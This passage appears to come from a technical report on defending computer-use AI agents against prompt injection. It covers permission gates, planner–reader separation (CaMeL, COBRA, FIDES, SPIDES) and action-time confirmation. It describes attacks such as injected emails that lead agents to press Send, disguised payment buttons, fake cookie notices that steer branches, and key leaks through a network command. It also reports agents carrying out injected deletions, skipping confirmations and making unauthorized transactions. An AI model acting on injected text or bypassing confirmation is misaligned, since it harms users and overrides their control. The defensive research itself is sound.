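*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects on similar grounds to using a language model as the monitor. Nobody can specify exactly which actions the monitor should allow in every situation, so nobody can prove that it will allow the right ones, and an attacker can target it with text too. The objection also applies to Anthropic's classifier. The reasons for using it anyway are practical. A model can judge actions that no written rule covers, and many users would otherwise switch the checks off.

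### A documented design: Osaurus

Osaurus, an app that lets AI agents operate other apps on a Mac, has published an unusually complete account of its gate, which allows or blocks each action. Its computer-use feature is experimental and off by default. The agent reads the screen mainly through the accessibility tree, and the model proposes one action at a time. The harness identifies the element the action refers to, checks whether the gate allows the action, and afterwards checks whether anything changed.

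The gate sorts actions into four kinds. *Read* means looking at the screen. *Navigate* covers scrolling, following links and switching apps. *Edit* covers changes the user can review or undo, such as typing in a field. *Consequential* actions are hard to undo or affect other people, such as sending, deleting and buying. Reading is always allowed, and the user picks one of five presets for the rest.

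| Kind of action | Read-only | Cautious | Balanced (default) | Trusted | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Allow | Confirm | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Edit | Deny | Confirm | Confirm | Allow | Allow |
| Consequential | Deny | Confirm | Confirm | Confirm | Allow |

A classifier assigns each action's kind, and it can use a button's label to raise the action's risk rating but never to lower it. A click on a button labelled "Send", "Delete" or "Purchase" always counts as consequential. A click on "Save", "OK" or a button with only an icon counts as at least an edit.

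Besides choosing a preset, the user can set a rule for a particular app and a limit for a particular agent. Both can make the preset stricter but never looser. If the user has made a list of permitted apps, the agent can use only those, whatever the other settings are. Sensitive apps, including Terminal and password managers, always require the user's approval, even under the Autonomous preset.

### The strictest layer wins

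Osaurus states its rule in words, but it is easy to write as a formula. Order the decisions by strictness, so that allow < confirm < deny. This reverses the order used for the one-way rule, which ranked flags by how much they permit. Order the kinds of action by risk, so that read < navigate < edit < consequential. Let *k* be the kind the gate assigns:

k = max(k₀, k₁)

Here k₀ is the kind suggested by the request alone, and k₁ is the kind suggested by the button's label. The decision is then

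D = max(M(k), A(k), L(k), G)

where M is the main setting, A the rule for the app, L the agent's limit, and G the stricter of the two guardrails.

Taking the maximum means that another layer can make the decision stricter but can't loosen it, so a developer can add a rule without checking whether it cancels an older one. The raise-only classifier also depends on riskier kinds of action never getting more lenient decisions. All five presets meet this condition, since the decisions in each column of the table never become more lenient from top to bottom. A custom preset that asked about edits but allowed consequential actions would violate it, because a label could then remove a question by raising the risk.

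Suppose a user has chosen the Autonomous preset but has told Osaurus to ask before consequential actions in Mail. Mail is on the list of permitted apps and doesn't count as sensitive. The user asks the agent to draft a reply to their landlord and leave the draft for the user to read. An email in the thread contains a false claim that the user has already agreed to have replies sent. The model acts on the claim and requests a click on "Send".

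| Input to the gate | Value | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Main setting | Autonomous | Allow |
| Rule for Mail | Ask before consequential actions | Confirm |
| Agent's limit | Autonomous | Allow |
| Guardrails | Permitted app, not sensitive | Allow |
| **Strictest** | | **Confirm** |

The click counts as consequential because of its label, and the rule for Mail requires confirmation, so the user sees a card with the app, the action and the button. The email's claim may explain why the model requested the click, but the formula doesn't include it. The table would therefore be the same if the email had contained no such claim and the model had requested the click by mistake.

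Claude Code works in much the same way. According to Anthropic, the program, not the model, enforces the permission rules, checking deny rules first, then ask, then allow. A rule that allows one command can't override a rule that denies a whole family of them, which is inconvenient for users who want to block all but one command. Many other systems let the more specific rule win. That is more flexible, but anyone who manages to add a specific rule can then override a general one.

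*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally models a gate that changes during a task. The gate's state is the set of tools the agent may use. Trusted inputs can add tools to the set, and reading untrusted content can only remove them. The developer fixes in advance which tools an untrusted read removes, so an attacker who controls the page can make the agent lose those tools but can't choose which ones it loses or restore any. This applies the one-way rule to tools instead of flags.

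### Google's policies and lists of permitted sites

Google provides part of the permission check with its Gemini models. When a model requests an action, Google may attach a safety decision that marks the action as allowed, in need of confirmation or blocked. Seven policies govern these decisions, on subjects such as payments, messages and legal agreements. A developer can switch off individual policies, for instance to let an agent archive old files without asking. Google treats this as a preference, and the service may still require confirmation.

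The developer's harness has to act on the decision, since Google's service doesn't carry out actions on the user's computer. In Google's sample code, the function meant to ask the user just prints the explanation and returns "CONTINUE". A developer who copied this placeholder unchanged would have a check that approves everything. Google also doesn't explain how much its safety decision depends on what the screenshot shows. A cautious developer would add their own rules and follow whichever decision is stricter, as Osaurus does with its layers.

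Google and OpenAI recommend an allow list, which names the sites an agent may visit and blocks the rest. Google says a blocklist of forbidden sites is a reasonable start but an allow list is safer, because nobody can list every dangerous site. The harness should check the address the browser reaches, since agents can arrive at a site through a search result or a redirect. Anthropic similarly warns that a rule that identifies GitHub downloads by the address in a typed command won't match a shortened link that redirects to GitHub.

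An allow list limits where the agent can send what it has read, although strangers can still post injected text on a permitted site. The GitHub attack on Operator depended on the agent passing the user's email address to a site the attacker controlled, and an allow list would have blocked that last step. It would not help if the agent posted the address on a permitted site where the attacker could read it.

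Lists of permitted actions need the same care. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code through instructions hidden in a code file. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran a network-testing command without asking. That seemingly harmless command could send out a user's secret keys in the address it looked up.

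### Misleading labels

Osaurus's classifier uses a button's label to identify risky clicks, and the app supplies that label. The raise-only rule prevents a label from lowering the risk, but a malicious app can avoid labels that raise it. In the formula, the attacker can set k₁ as low as they like, which leaves the gate with only k₀. For a click, k₀ may be no higher than navigate. In the landlord example, a button accurately labeled "Send" triggered the question. If a web page had labeled a message-sending button like an ordinary link, the gate might have let the click through. Jones and colleagues' disguised payment button worked this way on Operator.

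A developer can set a stricter default by treating every unfamiliar button as consequential, but the agent would then ask the user before almost every click. Osaurus applies a milder version of this default to buttons that have only an icon.

A better solution is to find out what the button does. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* presents CSAgent, which examines an app's code before any agent uses the app. A language model matches each button to the code that runs when someone presses it, and ordinary program analysis traces what that code does. The developer can then write a rule about the button's function instead of its name. This should work well for apps whose code is available, but it is less promising for websites, where much of the important code runs on the site's servers. The language model may also match a button to the wrong code.

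The gate can also wait until an action has an effect it can observe. The monitor in *Kairos* observes everything that enters or leaves the agent's environment. It can stage file changes until it has checked them and hold back messages to outsiders, which can't be recalled once sent. A misleading label doesn't affect this check if the monitor inspects the outgoing message itself. But the monitor still has to determine whether the user wanted that message sent. According to *Kairos*, a monitor that can only allow or block actions will sometimes block legitimate work or let attacks through, because it has incomplete information about the user's intentions.

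Checking where a path leads can matter a lot when an agent is allowed to delete files. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, gave agents permission to delete files in one folder and exposed them to text meant to make them delete others. The gate blocked all 83 attempts to delete files outside the folder. In 34 of them, the path appeared to be inside the permitted folder but was a link to somewhere else. Checking only the path itself would have allowed all 34.

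### Scripts that contain many actions

A gate that checks one click at a time covers less of what the agent does when the model writes programs. OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra write scripts, which the harness runs in a browser or desktop set aside for the task. One script can fill in a form, repeat a step 50 times and submit the result, but the gate may treat it as a single request.

OpenAI's sample harness shows each script to a person and asks for approval before running it. OpenAI describes this as a cautious demonstration. Few users could say reliably what a long script will do. Osaurus has a helper that writes short scripts in AppleScript, Apple's automation language, and also shows them to the user before running them. Users can turn this step off for work they trust, but they get a warning.

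For real products, OpenAI tells developers to put the checks inside the functions that a script calls. If the script can send messages only through the harness's own "send" function, the gate can be applied to every message, even in the middle of a loop. The script must have no other way to send messages, so OpenAI says to run it in an isolated environment with restricted network access. It warns that some common ways of restricting a script within Python or JavaScript are not security boundaries.

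Claude Code splits up commands that the model has joined and requires permission for each part. Anthropic acknowledges that the rules match the text of a command, so starting the same program in a different way may get past a rule that blocks it. When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code also drops rules broad enough to permit arbitrary programs. Otherwise, the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the classifier.

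### Permission that is too broad

The gate does not prevent an attacker from using permissions the agent already has. In Leong's experiment, some of the injected text contained requests for deletions inside the permitted folder, and the agents carried them out in 31 of 42 trials. The gate worked as designed, because the user's settings allowed deletions there and it could not distinguish unwanted deletions from wanted ones. The three models tested, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the strongest, and they received the text through stored notes instead of a screen. A more resistant model would probably attempt fewer of these deletions, but the gate would still allow those it attempted.

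Osaurus's Autonomous preset carries the same risk. If the user in the earlier example had not made a separate rule for Mail, every layer would have returned "allow" and the reply would have gone out, even though the false claim had not changed any settings. The Trusted preset is safer because it always asks before consequential actions, but it runs edits without asking, so an injected instruction could still rewrite a document.

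Narrower permissions reduce the damage an injection can do. A user can allow deletions in a temporary folder instead of the whole disk, or one payment to a named supplier instead of payments in general. *Agenra* also supports quotas on how many times an agent may attempt an action, and failed attempts count. But people often don't know at the start which permissions a task will need. A harness can ask them when a risky action comes up, or it can make the agent commit to a plan before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written.

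## Can an agent make its plan before it looks at the screen?

If an agent settles its plan before it reads anything an attacker could have written, injected text can't add steps to it. The strictest version uses two models. The planner works from the user's request and never sees observed content. The other model reads that content but can only return values for the plan to use, such as a date or a yes-or-no answer. The programmer Simon Willison described this "dual LLM" pattern in 2023.

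### CaMeL and named tools

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies the pattern to agents that call named tools. Its planner turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). An ordinary software interpreter then runs the program one instruction at a time.

In one test task, the program fetches an article that Bob posted in a chat channel, has the second model summarize it, and sends the summary to Alice. If the article contains an instruction to send Alice's messages to a stranger, it may distort the summary, but the program still sends just one message, to Alice.

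Sometimes a program has to take a sensitive value, such as a recipient's address, from untrusted text. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its origin and who may read it, and a policy checks the tags before each tool call. According to Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), who later adapted CaMeL to screens, such a policy can stop a confidential document from being sent to an address from an injected email. Someone who understands the tools has to write these policies by hand.

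### Planning for an unseen screen

CaMeL's programs for named tools are short, averaging about five tool calls and four branches. A desktop is much less predictable. The planner has no information about whether a browser is open, whether a cookie notice covers the page or where any button is. Ordinary agents handle this by checking a new screenshot before each action, but a planner separated from screen content can't do that.

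In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues argue that screens vary endlessly but that the situations an agent meets are fairly predictable. Their planner writes one complete program with a branch for each situation it expects. These programs average 41 tool calls, 40 branches and 213 lines, and roughly half of each program is fallbacks that a given run never uses.

The program can call the screen-reading model only through a few fixed functions. One returns a short description of the screen. Another returns the position of an element that matches a description. A third compares the model's reading of the screen with a condition the planner wrote in advance, and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. The program stores the results in variables, and the planner never receives them.

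The researchers told the planner to observe the screen and verify its assumption before acting. With this guidance and the checking function, the agent completed 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts, compared with 11 without them.

### A plan with one branch

Suppose a user asks for this month's forecast for Manchester. A simplified plan might be:

1. Open a weather site.
2. Get a description of the screen and check whether a cookie notice is visible.
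3. If it is, find the button that declines cookies and click it.
4. Find the link to the monthly forecast and click it.
5. Read the forecast and show it to the user.

Suppose a stranger's comment on the page contains an order to open the user's email and forward some messages, and the comment completely fools the screen-reading model in step 2. The model can copy the order into its description, but the interpreter stores the description as text and never runs it. The check can return only one of three answers, so the program goes on to step 3 or step 4. No step opens the user's email, and the planner, the only component that could have added one, finished before the page loaded.

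This property is called control-flow integrity. Let *P* be the plan and Paths(*P*) the set of all instruction sequences that its branches and loops permit. Then for any screen content *s*,

run(*P*, *s*) ∈ Paths(*P*)

Screen content can affect which path the program takes, but it can't add a path, even if the screen-reading model is easily misled by injected text.

The guarantee covers instructions, though, not their effects. The difference hardly matters with named tools, but a click's effect depends on its position, which here comes from the screen-reading model. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) point out in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* that a misled model can return the wrong element's position. The program then runs exactly as written, but step 4 might press a button that buys a subscription. Control-flow integrity is therefore much weaker on a screen than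 for CaMeL's original tools, and the harness still needs an action gate.

### How many tasks the agent still completes

Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on the OSWorld desktop tasks. That comparison is generous because it allows their design five attempts at each task and the ordinary agent only one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an ordinary agent, completed 109 tasks. With a separate planner and Claude reading the screen, the agent completed 62 of those 109 within five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first. Allowing five attempts is reasonable on a benchmark that checks each result automatically, but less reasonable on a real computer, where a failed attempt may already have sent an email.

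The reported gain of up to 19% for small open models has the same problem. It comes from comparing three attempts with one, and it includes 30 tasks that the benchmark counts as successes by default. On the other 339 tasks, with one attempt each, UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 17.7% as an ordinary agent and 15.0% under separation, even though a much larger model did the planning.

In a later study, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter design called COBRA on 361 tasks from a version of OSWorld that also offers named tools. They gave both kinds of agent up to five attempts.

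| Ordinary agent | Completed | COBRA | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 23.5% | GPT-5 plans, UI-TARS reads the screen | 36.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.1% | Kimi K2.5 in both roles | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.0% | Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles | 38.8% |

The first row mostly shows the benefit of adding GPT-5. In each of the other two rows, the model stays the same, and separation reduced the number of completed tasks by about two-fifths with Kimi K2.5 and a quarter with Sonnet 5.

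Better planners may narrow the gap. In the earlier study, swapping the screen-reading model changed the result by only about three percentage points, but nine planners completed from 4 to 12 of 17 tasks. But ordinary agents have also improved, and neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026.

The planner runs only once, so the extra computation is modest. The CaMeL version used 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. The split also helps privacy, because a company's remote model can do the planning while a local one reads the user's screen.

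### Branch steering

An attacker who can't add a step may still be able to choose among the steps already there. In the forecast example, if an advertisement looks like a cookie notice, the check in step 2 returns OK, step 3 finds the false button, and the click takes the browser to the attacker's site, even though the planner wrote every instruction that ran. Foerster and colleagues use the term "branch steering" for this and any other use of a false visual cue to corrupt the values a plan depends on.

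One demonstrated attack used advertisements that imitated cookie notices, which are a convenient target because almost every browsing plan has to deal with them. A second attack altered the pixels of a banner so that the screen-reading model chose the wrong link on a page about medicines and gave a plausible reason for its choice.

Two defences that use another model to check the first were also tested. One had the other model compare the proposed click with the page's underlying structure. This worked when the structure still identified the region as an advertisement, but failed when the advertiser controlled that part of the structure too. The other defence gave the screenshot and the first model's answer to an independent model. In ten trials each, against different versions of the false cookie notice, the first defence caught six attacks and the second caught five. The first also raised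 false alarms on four of 17 harmless tasks and the second on three, usually because they mistook a real cookie notice for a fake one. Neither defence caught the altered banner. Adding the second defence raised token use to 6.6 times that of the undefended agent.

The harm an attacker can still do depends on the plan. One wrong answer is enough to send the browser to another site or make the task fail. An attacker can redirect a bank transfer only if the user has asked for one, and usually needs at least two wrong answers that fit together, such as the recipient and the confirmation button. Stealing data normally requires a plan that already reads something private and then sends something. Serious harm is therefore a greater concern for agents that pay bills than for agents that look up forecasts.

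Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark of attacks written to work inside an agent's plan. Of the 74 they tried on both designs, 67 succeeded against an ordinary agent and 65 against the CaMeL version, so separation alone gave almost no protection. Separation does much better against injections that require actions outside the plan, and it stopped all 51 OS-Harm injection cases they ran.

### Limits for each branch

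COBRA adds limits to every branch of the plan before the agent reads anything. On a given branch, the program may contact only certain sites, make only certain requests and send only certain values. COBRA checks the network requests that clicks produce, such as a request to approve a loan, rather than the clicks themselves. It is in effect an action gate whose rules change as the plan proceeds.

None of the benchmark's 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA, which completed 97% as many harmless tasks as the CaMeL version. The same team wrote the benchmark and the defence, so COBRA may not do as well against other people's attacks. The limits also come from a model. When the researchers compared 30 sets of limits with their own, 28 were right, one was too strict and one let through an unauthorized operation.

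COBRA works best with a map of the operations each site offers, but few sites publish one. Without a map, it can restrict only which sites the agent contacts. In another test, all 14 attacks that stayed on a permitted site succeeded without maps, and none succeeded with them. COBRA also can't check a price that appears on the screen but not in the request, and its network checks miss a desktop program that writes directly to the user's files.

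### Labels instead of a fixed plan

A fixed plan is awkward when the planner can't predict what it will need. FIDES, the Microsoft design that labels data by trustworthiness, lets the planner choose one step at a time. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes how the harness keeps untrusted content, such as a stranger's email, away from the planner by replacing it with the name of a variable. The planner can pass that variable to a tool without seeing its contents.

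The planner can also have an isolated model answer a question about the hidden text in a format the planner sets beforehand. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits. That is too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may let the planner use the answer in a consequential action. However, the answer can still be false, and a single false bit is enough for branch steering.

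When Foerster and colleagues adapted FIDES to screens, they had to give the planner yes-or-no answers about the screen, because otherwise it couldn't react to anything. Enough answers could reveal the whole screen, so they capped the number of actions, function calls and uses of each answer. This version completed 20 of 60 tasks on the first attempt, against 25 for the fixed plan. It used almost 30 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, because the planner reprocessed the history at every step. On 17 tasks, the model fees were $76, against $5.40 for the fixed plan.

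Labels can also miss the influence of untrusted text on which branch an agent takes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes an agent that asks a question about untrusted text and sends the number 1 after one answer and 0 after another. Both numbers were already in the plan, so labels that track only data mark them as trusted, even though the untrusted text determined which one the agent sent. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to catch this influence by also labelling what happens inside such a branch. A typical plan for using a screen has about 24 branches that depend on what the model reads, so strict mode would probably mark most clicks as untrusted.

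### What a label means for a click

Labels work well for a tool that sends messages, because a policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the body. A click made from a screenshot has only a position, which always comes from reading the screen. Requiring trusted inputs would therefore block every click, and exempting positions from that rule would allow the agent to click a fake button.

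*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by not using screenshots. Its browser agent reads the page's structure, so it can specify each click by element. The user lists the sites they trust, and the owners of those sites label each part of a page, for example marking the shop's own text as trusted and customer reviews as untrusted. The harness hides the untrusted parts from the planner.

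The policy then depends on where a click leads. On a trusted site, where the user may have an account, every click counts as consequential and needs either trusted inputs or the user's approval. On other sites, the policy controls only what information the agent may send. Treating every click on a trusted site as consequential is cautious, since most clicks on a shopping site don't buy anything, but it means the harness doesn't have to work out what each button does.

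The researchers built 28 linked websites with 56 harmless tasks and 56 attacks. As a worst case, they let the attacker dictate a model's output whenever it had read untrusted content. No attack succeeded. The agent completed 67 to 86% of the tasks, depending on the model, and asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. The test assumed a user who always recognizes an unsafe request, but real users will make mistakes.

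SPIDES also depends heavily on site owners. On a trusted site, unlabeled elements count as trusted, so an owner who forgets to label the reviews exposes the agent to them. An earlier design suggests that the labeling is manageable. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) replaced untrusted parts of pages with placeholders and needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to cover GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. On ten purpose-built sites, its agents completed about as many tasks as they did without masking, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. But its planner could act freely on the short answers it received about hidden text, and 5 to 7% of attacks succeeded this way in the SPIDES tests.

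Restrictions also accumulate as labels spread. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call this "label creep" in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. In their simulations, its severity depended strongly on the size of the system and on which agents had which tools.

### Replacing clicks with named functions

Piet and colleagues propose planning with trusted functions instead of clicks. Each website would have its own set, such as one function that searches the catalogue and one that adds an item to the basket, so the planner would again know what each step does. They examined 860 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses copies of websites, and judged that a program could be written in advance for every task if the functions existed. For 81% of the tasks, the program wouldn't need a model to read anything while it ran. However, the functions often don't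 exist. The WebArena forum's interface for other programs covers only 33% of the forum tasks.

Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, built the missing functions by hand for four of the sites and tested an agent called Baya on those sites. Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks, compared with 66.7% for an ordinary agent with the same interface information and 55.1% for one limited to the browser. In a separate test, no injection attacks succeeded against Baya, while 16.2% succeeded against the first of these other agents and 25.5% against the second. Baya took 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 and 60 for the other two.

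So separation does not have to reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. The losses on OSWorld seem to come largely from guessing what an unseen screen will look like, and named functions remove most of that guessing. But instead of the agent reading the screen, someone has to write and maintain functions for every site, which gives up the main advantage of a computer-use agent.

Baya can also revise a failed plan up to three times, which reopens a channel to the planner. If an error message quoted a product review, an attacker could use the review to send text to the planner. Baya therefore passes back only diagnostics from the trusted functions, such as the name of a missing field. Its guarantee depends on those functions never including website content in an error.

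Planning before looking at the screen probably suits a company that repeats the same few tasks on the same few sites, because it can write the functions once and the guarantee doesn't weaken when attackers improve. But current versions can't do many of the tasks a person might want help with in whatever program is open, and they can still be tricked into clicking the wrong thing.

Some requests don't fit a fixed plan. If a user asks an agent to open an email from their boss and follow the instructions in it, a planner that can't read the email can't write the steps. Piet and colleagues found no such task in WebArena, but benchmark writers have to specify each goal clearly enough to mark the result. Users have no such reason to be precise, so these open-ended requests may be more common in real use than in the benchmark.

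## Why ask the user at the moment of action?

Someone who tells an agent to follow the instructions in an email can't know in advance what they are agreeing to. The harness can let the agent read the email and do whatever is safe, then stop and ask the user immediately before each risky action instead of at the start of the task. This is called action-time confirmation.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel room in York for a weekend in March. At the start, the harness can only ask something general, such as whether the agent may pay for a room, because nobody knows yet which hotel has space, what it costs or whether the booking is refundable. Once the agent has filled in the form, the harness can ask whether to pay the Station Hotel £212 for two nights from 12 March, with no refund. The user can then check each detail, and may well refuse because the booking is non-refundable.

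The general permission also still applies while the agent reads pages written by other people. If injected text presents a second deposit as a required step, the agent already has permission to pay it, so the attacker doesn't need to fake an approval. Leong's injected deletions inside the permitted folder succeeded for the same reason. By contrast, approval for the £212 payment covers only that payment.

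Asking for approval at the start of a task has advantages. The user is at the computer then, but may be asleep when the agent reaches the payment page. The agent also hasn't read anything an attacker wrote yet, whereas a later question may describe a page that has already misled the model. And people who get too many questions stop reading them. A good compromise is to set a limit at the start, such as one payment of at most £250, and still ask before paying. The limit holds even if the user approves the payment carelessly.

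OpenAI recommends that developers have the agent finish as much of the task as it safely can before asking the user, rather than asking at the start. The question should explain the action and its risk. In OpenAI's booking demo, the agent fills in a fictional reservation, the program asks for approval before submitting it, and the program then checks what the site saved.

### OpenAI's three levels

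OpenAI sorts risky actions into three levels, according to who must act or agree and when.

| Level | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over to the user | The user performs the step | The final step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning or a paywall |
| Always confirm at action time | The agent asks immediately before acting | Making a payment; deleting data; sending or posting something as the user; changing account permissions; installing newly downloaded software; solving a CAPTCHA |
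| Prior approval can suffice | The agent proceeds if the user's first prompt explicitly allows it, and otherwise asks | Logging in to a site the user asked to visit; passing an age check; uploading, moving or renaming files |

At the first level, the agent shouldn't take the step even if the user would agree to it. A user who finishes a password change by hand can keep the new password out of the model's input. A browser's security warning is meant to stop people from trusting a dangerous site, and an agent misled by that site can't reliably judge whether to bypass it.

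The levels don't follow severity exactly. The agent must always confirm before unsubscribing from notifications, which is usually easy to undo. But it can upload a file if the user approved it earlier, even though the user may never be able to take the file back. OpenAI's separate rules on sensitive data reduce this problem by requiring narrow, specific consent for uploads that would change who can see private information.

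### Prior approval and private data

Prior approval counts only if the user gave it in their initial prompt. Text in the target app has no authority to give permission, for the reasons given in the argument from channels. The user also writes the initial prompt before the agent opens the app, so nothing the agent reads there can have influenced that prompt.

The approval also has to specify the data and the recipient. An instruction to enter the user's date of birth and allergies in a clinic's registration form does both. If the user only says to enter whatever the clinic needs, the agent should ask before typing private details, because the user hasn't said which data to share.

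OpenAI treats typing sensitive data into a form as transmitting it, even if nobody presses the submit button. A web page can run code at each keystroke, so the site can receive the data while the agent is still typing. If the agent waited until it was about to submit the form to ask the user, the site could already have the data.

Private data is therefore an exception to the rule that an agent should finish as much as it can before asking the user. On the clinic's form, the agent should pause before the first private field that the user's prompt doesn't cover and explain what it will share, with whom and why. It must not guess any details it lacks.

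OpenAI's definition of sensitive data includes contact details and browsing history as well as passwords and medical records. Read literally, it would require an agent to ask before typing the user's email address into almost any form. Users can avoid many of these interruptions by naming the data and the recipient in the first prompt.

### Several actions in one turn

A model can request several actions in one response, such as clicking on a message box, typing a reply and pressing "Send". Like OpenAI, Anthropic tells developers to check for any needed confirmation before each action runs. Anthropic explains that one batch can complete a multistep action. If a harness asked the user only after the whole batch had run, the message would already be sent. If it checked only the first action, which is a harmless click, it would send the message without asking.

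Approving the whole batch in advance has the same weakness as approving a task at the start, because later actions depend on what earlier ones did. Anthropic points out that typed text goes into whatever the preceding click selected. If a click meant for a private notes field lands in a public comment box, the agent types the private text into the public box.

Anthropic therefore tells developers to run the actions in order, stop at the first failure and report to Claude that the remaining actions did not run. A harness can handle a user's refusal in much the same way. Developers can also limit Claude to one action per turn, which simplifies checking but requires more exchanges with the model.

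OpenAI permits an agent to ask the user once about several actions when they are imminent and well defined, but warns against including unclear future steps. For example, an agent could ask once about deleting three named files, but not about deleting those files and anything similar it finds later.

### The screen can change after the user agrees

An approval can be out of date by the time the harness acts on it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because the program checks one state and then acts on another. Asking the user lengthens the gap between the check and the action, since a click may follow a screenshot within seconds but a user may take several minutes to answer. In that time the price may change, the button may move, or a dialog may open over it.

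The usual remedy is *binding*, which makes an approval valid only for the exact action the user was shown. OpenAI's sample program that limits clicks to a single control includes a basic version. If the control's top left corner is at (x₀, y₀), and the control has width *w* and height *h*, a click at (x, y) passes only if

x₀ ≤ x < x₀ + w and y₀ ≤ y < y₀ + h

The program applies this test when the model requests the click and again just before clicking. If the second test fails, the program raises an error.

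The test checks only the control's position. On the hotel's site, the button could stay in place while the total rose from £212 to £260. A dialog could also cover the button without moving it. A harness for real bookings would need to reread the hotel, dates and amount, compare them with what the user approved, and ask again if they differ. Where possible, it should also check the request the browser is about to send, as COBRA does. Even then, the page could change between the second check and the click, but that gap is much shorter than the time a person takes to answer.

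OpenAI is stricter about programs in which the developer lists every allowed action in full and the model only picks one. It tells developers to discard the choices whenever the page changes. This is safer but could be impractical on a page where an advertisement or countdown changes every few seconds.

### The visual confused deputy

*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why an agent may click something its model didn't intend: the screen may change, the model may misjudge where a button is, or compromised software may alter the screenshot before the model receives it. The name refers to Hardy's compiler, which used a valid permission on the wrong file.

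In their definition, the model receives a screenshot s′ and produces an action *a* = f(s′). A visual confused deputy event occurs when the coordinates of *a* fall on one element of the real display, but the model meant to select another:

e_actual ≠ e_perceived

A confirmation can fail even when there is no attacker and the user answers correctly. The user may approve an accurate description of a harmless click, and the harness may then press the button next to the intended one.

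The researchers demonstrated the altered-screenshot case on a mock dashboard for a security team. The altered image showed a routine button, but clicking there opened a dialog for resetting login credentials. They sent a click to where they expected a model to click, without running a model, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it would succeed.

One defence checks every click before it runs, using software outside the agent. One part compares a small image of the click target with stored examples of permitted and restricted buttons. The other compares the model's stated reasoning with stored descriptions of safe and dangerous actions. In the basic version, either part can block the click. The check takes about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre chip.

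Liu and colleagues tested the defence on 260 screenshots from professional software, with one correct click and three simulated wrong clicks for each. In the best version, the reasoning part could block a click that the image part had allowed, but could not allow one that the image part had blocked. This version caught 87.4% of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of the correct ones. The resulting false alarm rate of 11.2% is high for an agent that clicks often. If the errors were independent, a task with 20 correct clicks would have about a 91% chance of at least one unnecessary block.

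The reasoning part matters most for buttons such as "Send", which look the same whether or not the message is harmful. In 20 scenarios with such buttons, the image part caught none of the harmful clicks and the reasoning part caught all of them. However, the reasoning in the harmful scenarios openly stated a bad purpose, such as sending stolen keys. A model fooled by injected text would probably describe the same click as a routine step, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the reasoning part protects against injection.

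On 13 scenarios based on OS-Harm, the defence blocked all seven harmful clicks but also two of the six safe ones. Only one of the seven correct blocks came from detecting a mismatch between the model's intended action and where it clicked. The other six were based mostly on how dangerous the button looked. The two false alarms were a legitimate email and a deletion the user had requested. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the check more context from the screen or asking a person about such cases.

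The defence is claimed to address misjudged positions and, in part, altered screenshots, but it is not claimed to address changes after the screenshot. A harness could reduce that gap by capturing a fresh image directly from the display just before clicking.

### How reliably models ask

In early figures OpenAI published in January 2025, Operator made 13 mistakes on 100 typical tasks when run without safeguards. The user could easily have reversed eight of them. The other five were more serious: Operator sent an email to the wrong recipient, ordered the wrong food, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and twice removed labels from many emails at once.

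OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks in 20 categories, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. This measure doesn't count unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. Asking helps only if the user spots the problem, such as the wrong date on a reminder.

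OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives confirmation scores for seven later models, four of which are shown in the table. The highest possible score is 1.00.

| Type of action | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial transaction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| High-stakes communication | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| General confirmation | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

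OpenAI does not define the score, so it may not be comparable with Operator's 92%. If it, like Operator's figure, measures how often the model asks when it should, GPT-5.6 Sol skips about 7% of general confirmations but only 1 to 2% of those for payments and important messages. The general score stayed between 0.91 and 0.94 for all seven models, with no noticeable improvement in newer ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports harmful or unauthorized outcomes rather than how often the model asked the user. In the workplace tests where GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions, every task could be completed safely. The table gives the overall rate of these outcomes with and without a written policy on when to ask.

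| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
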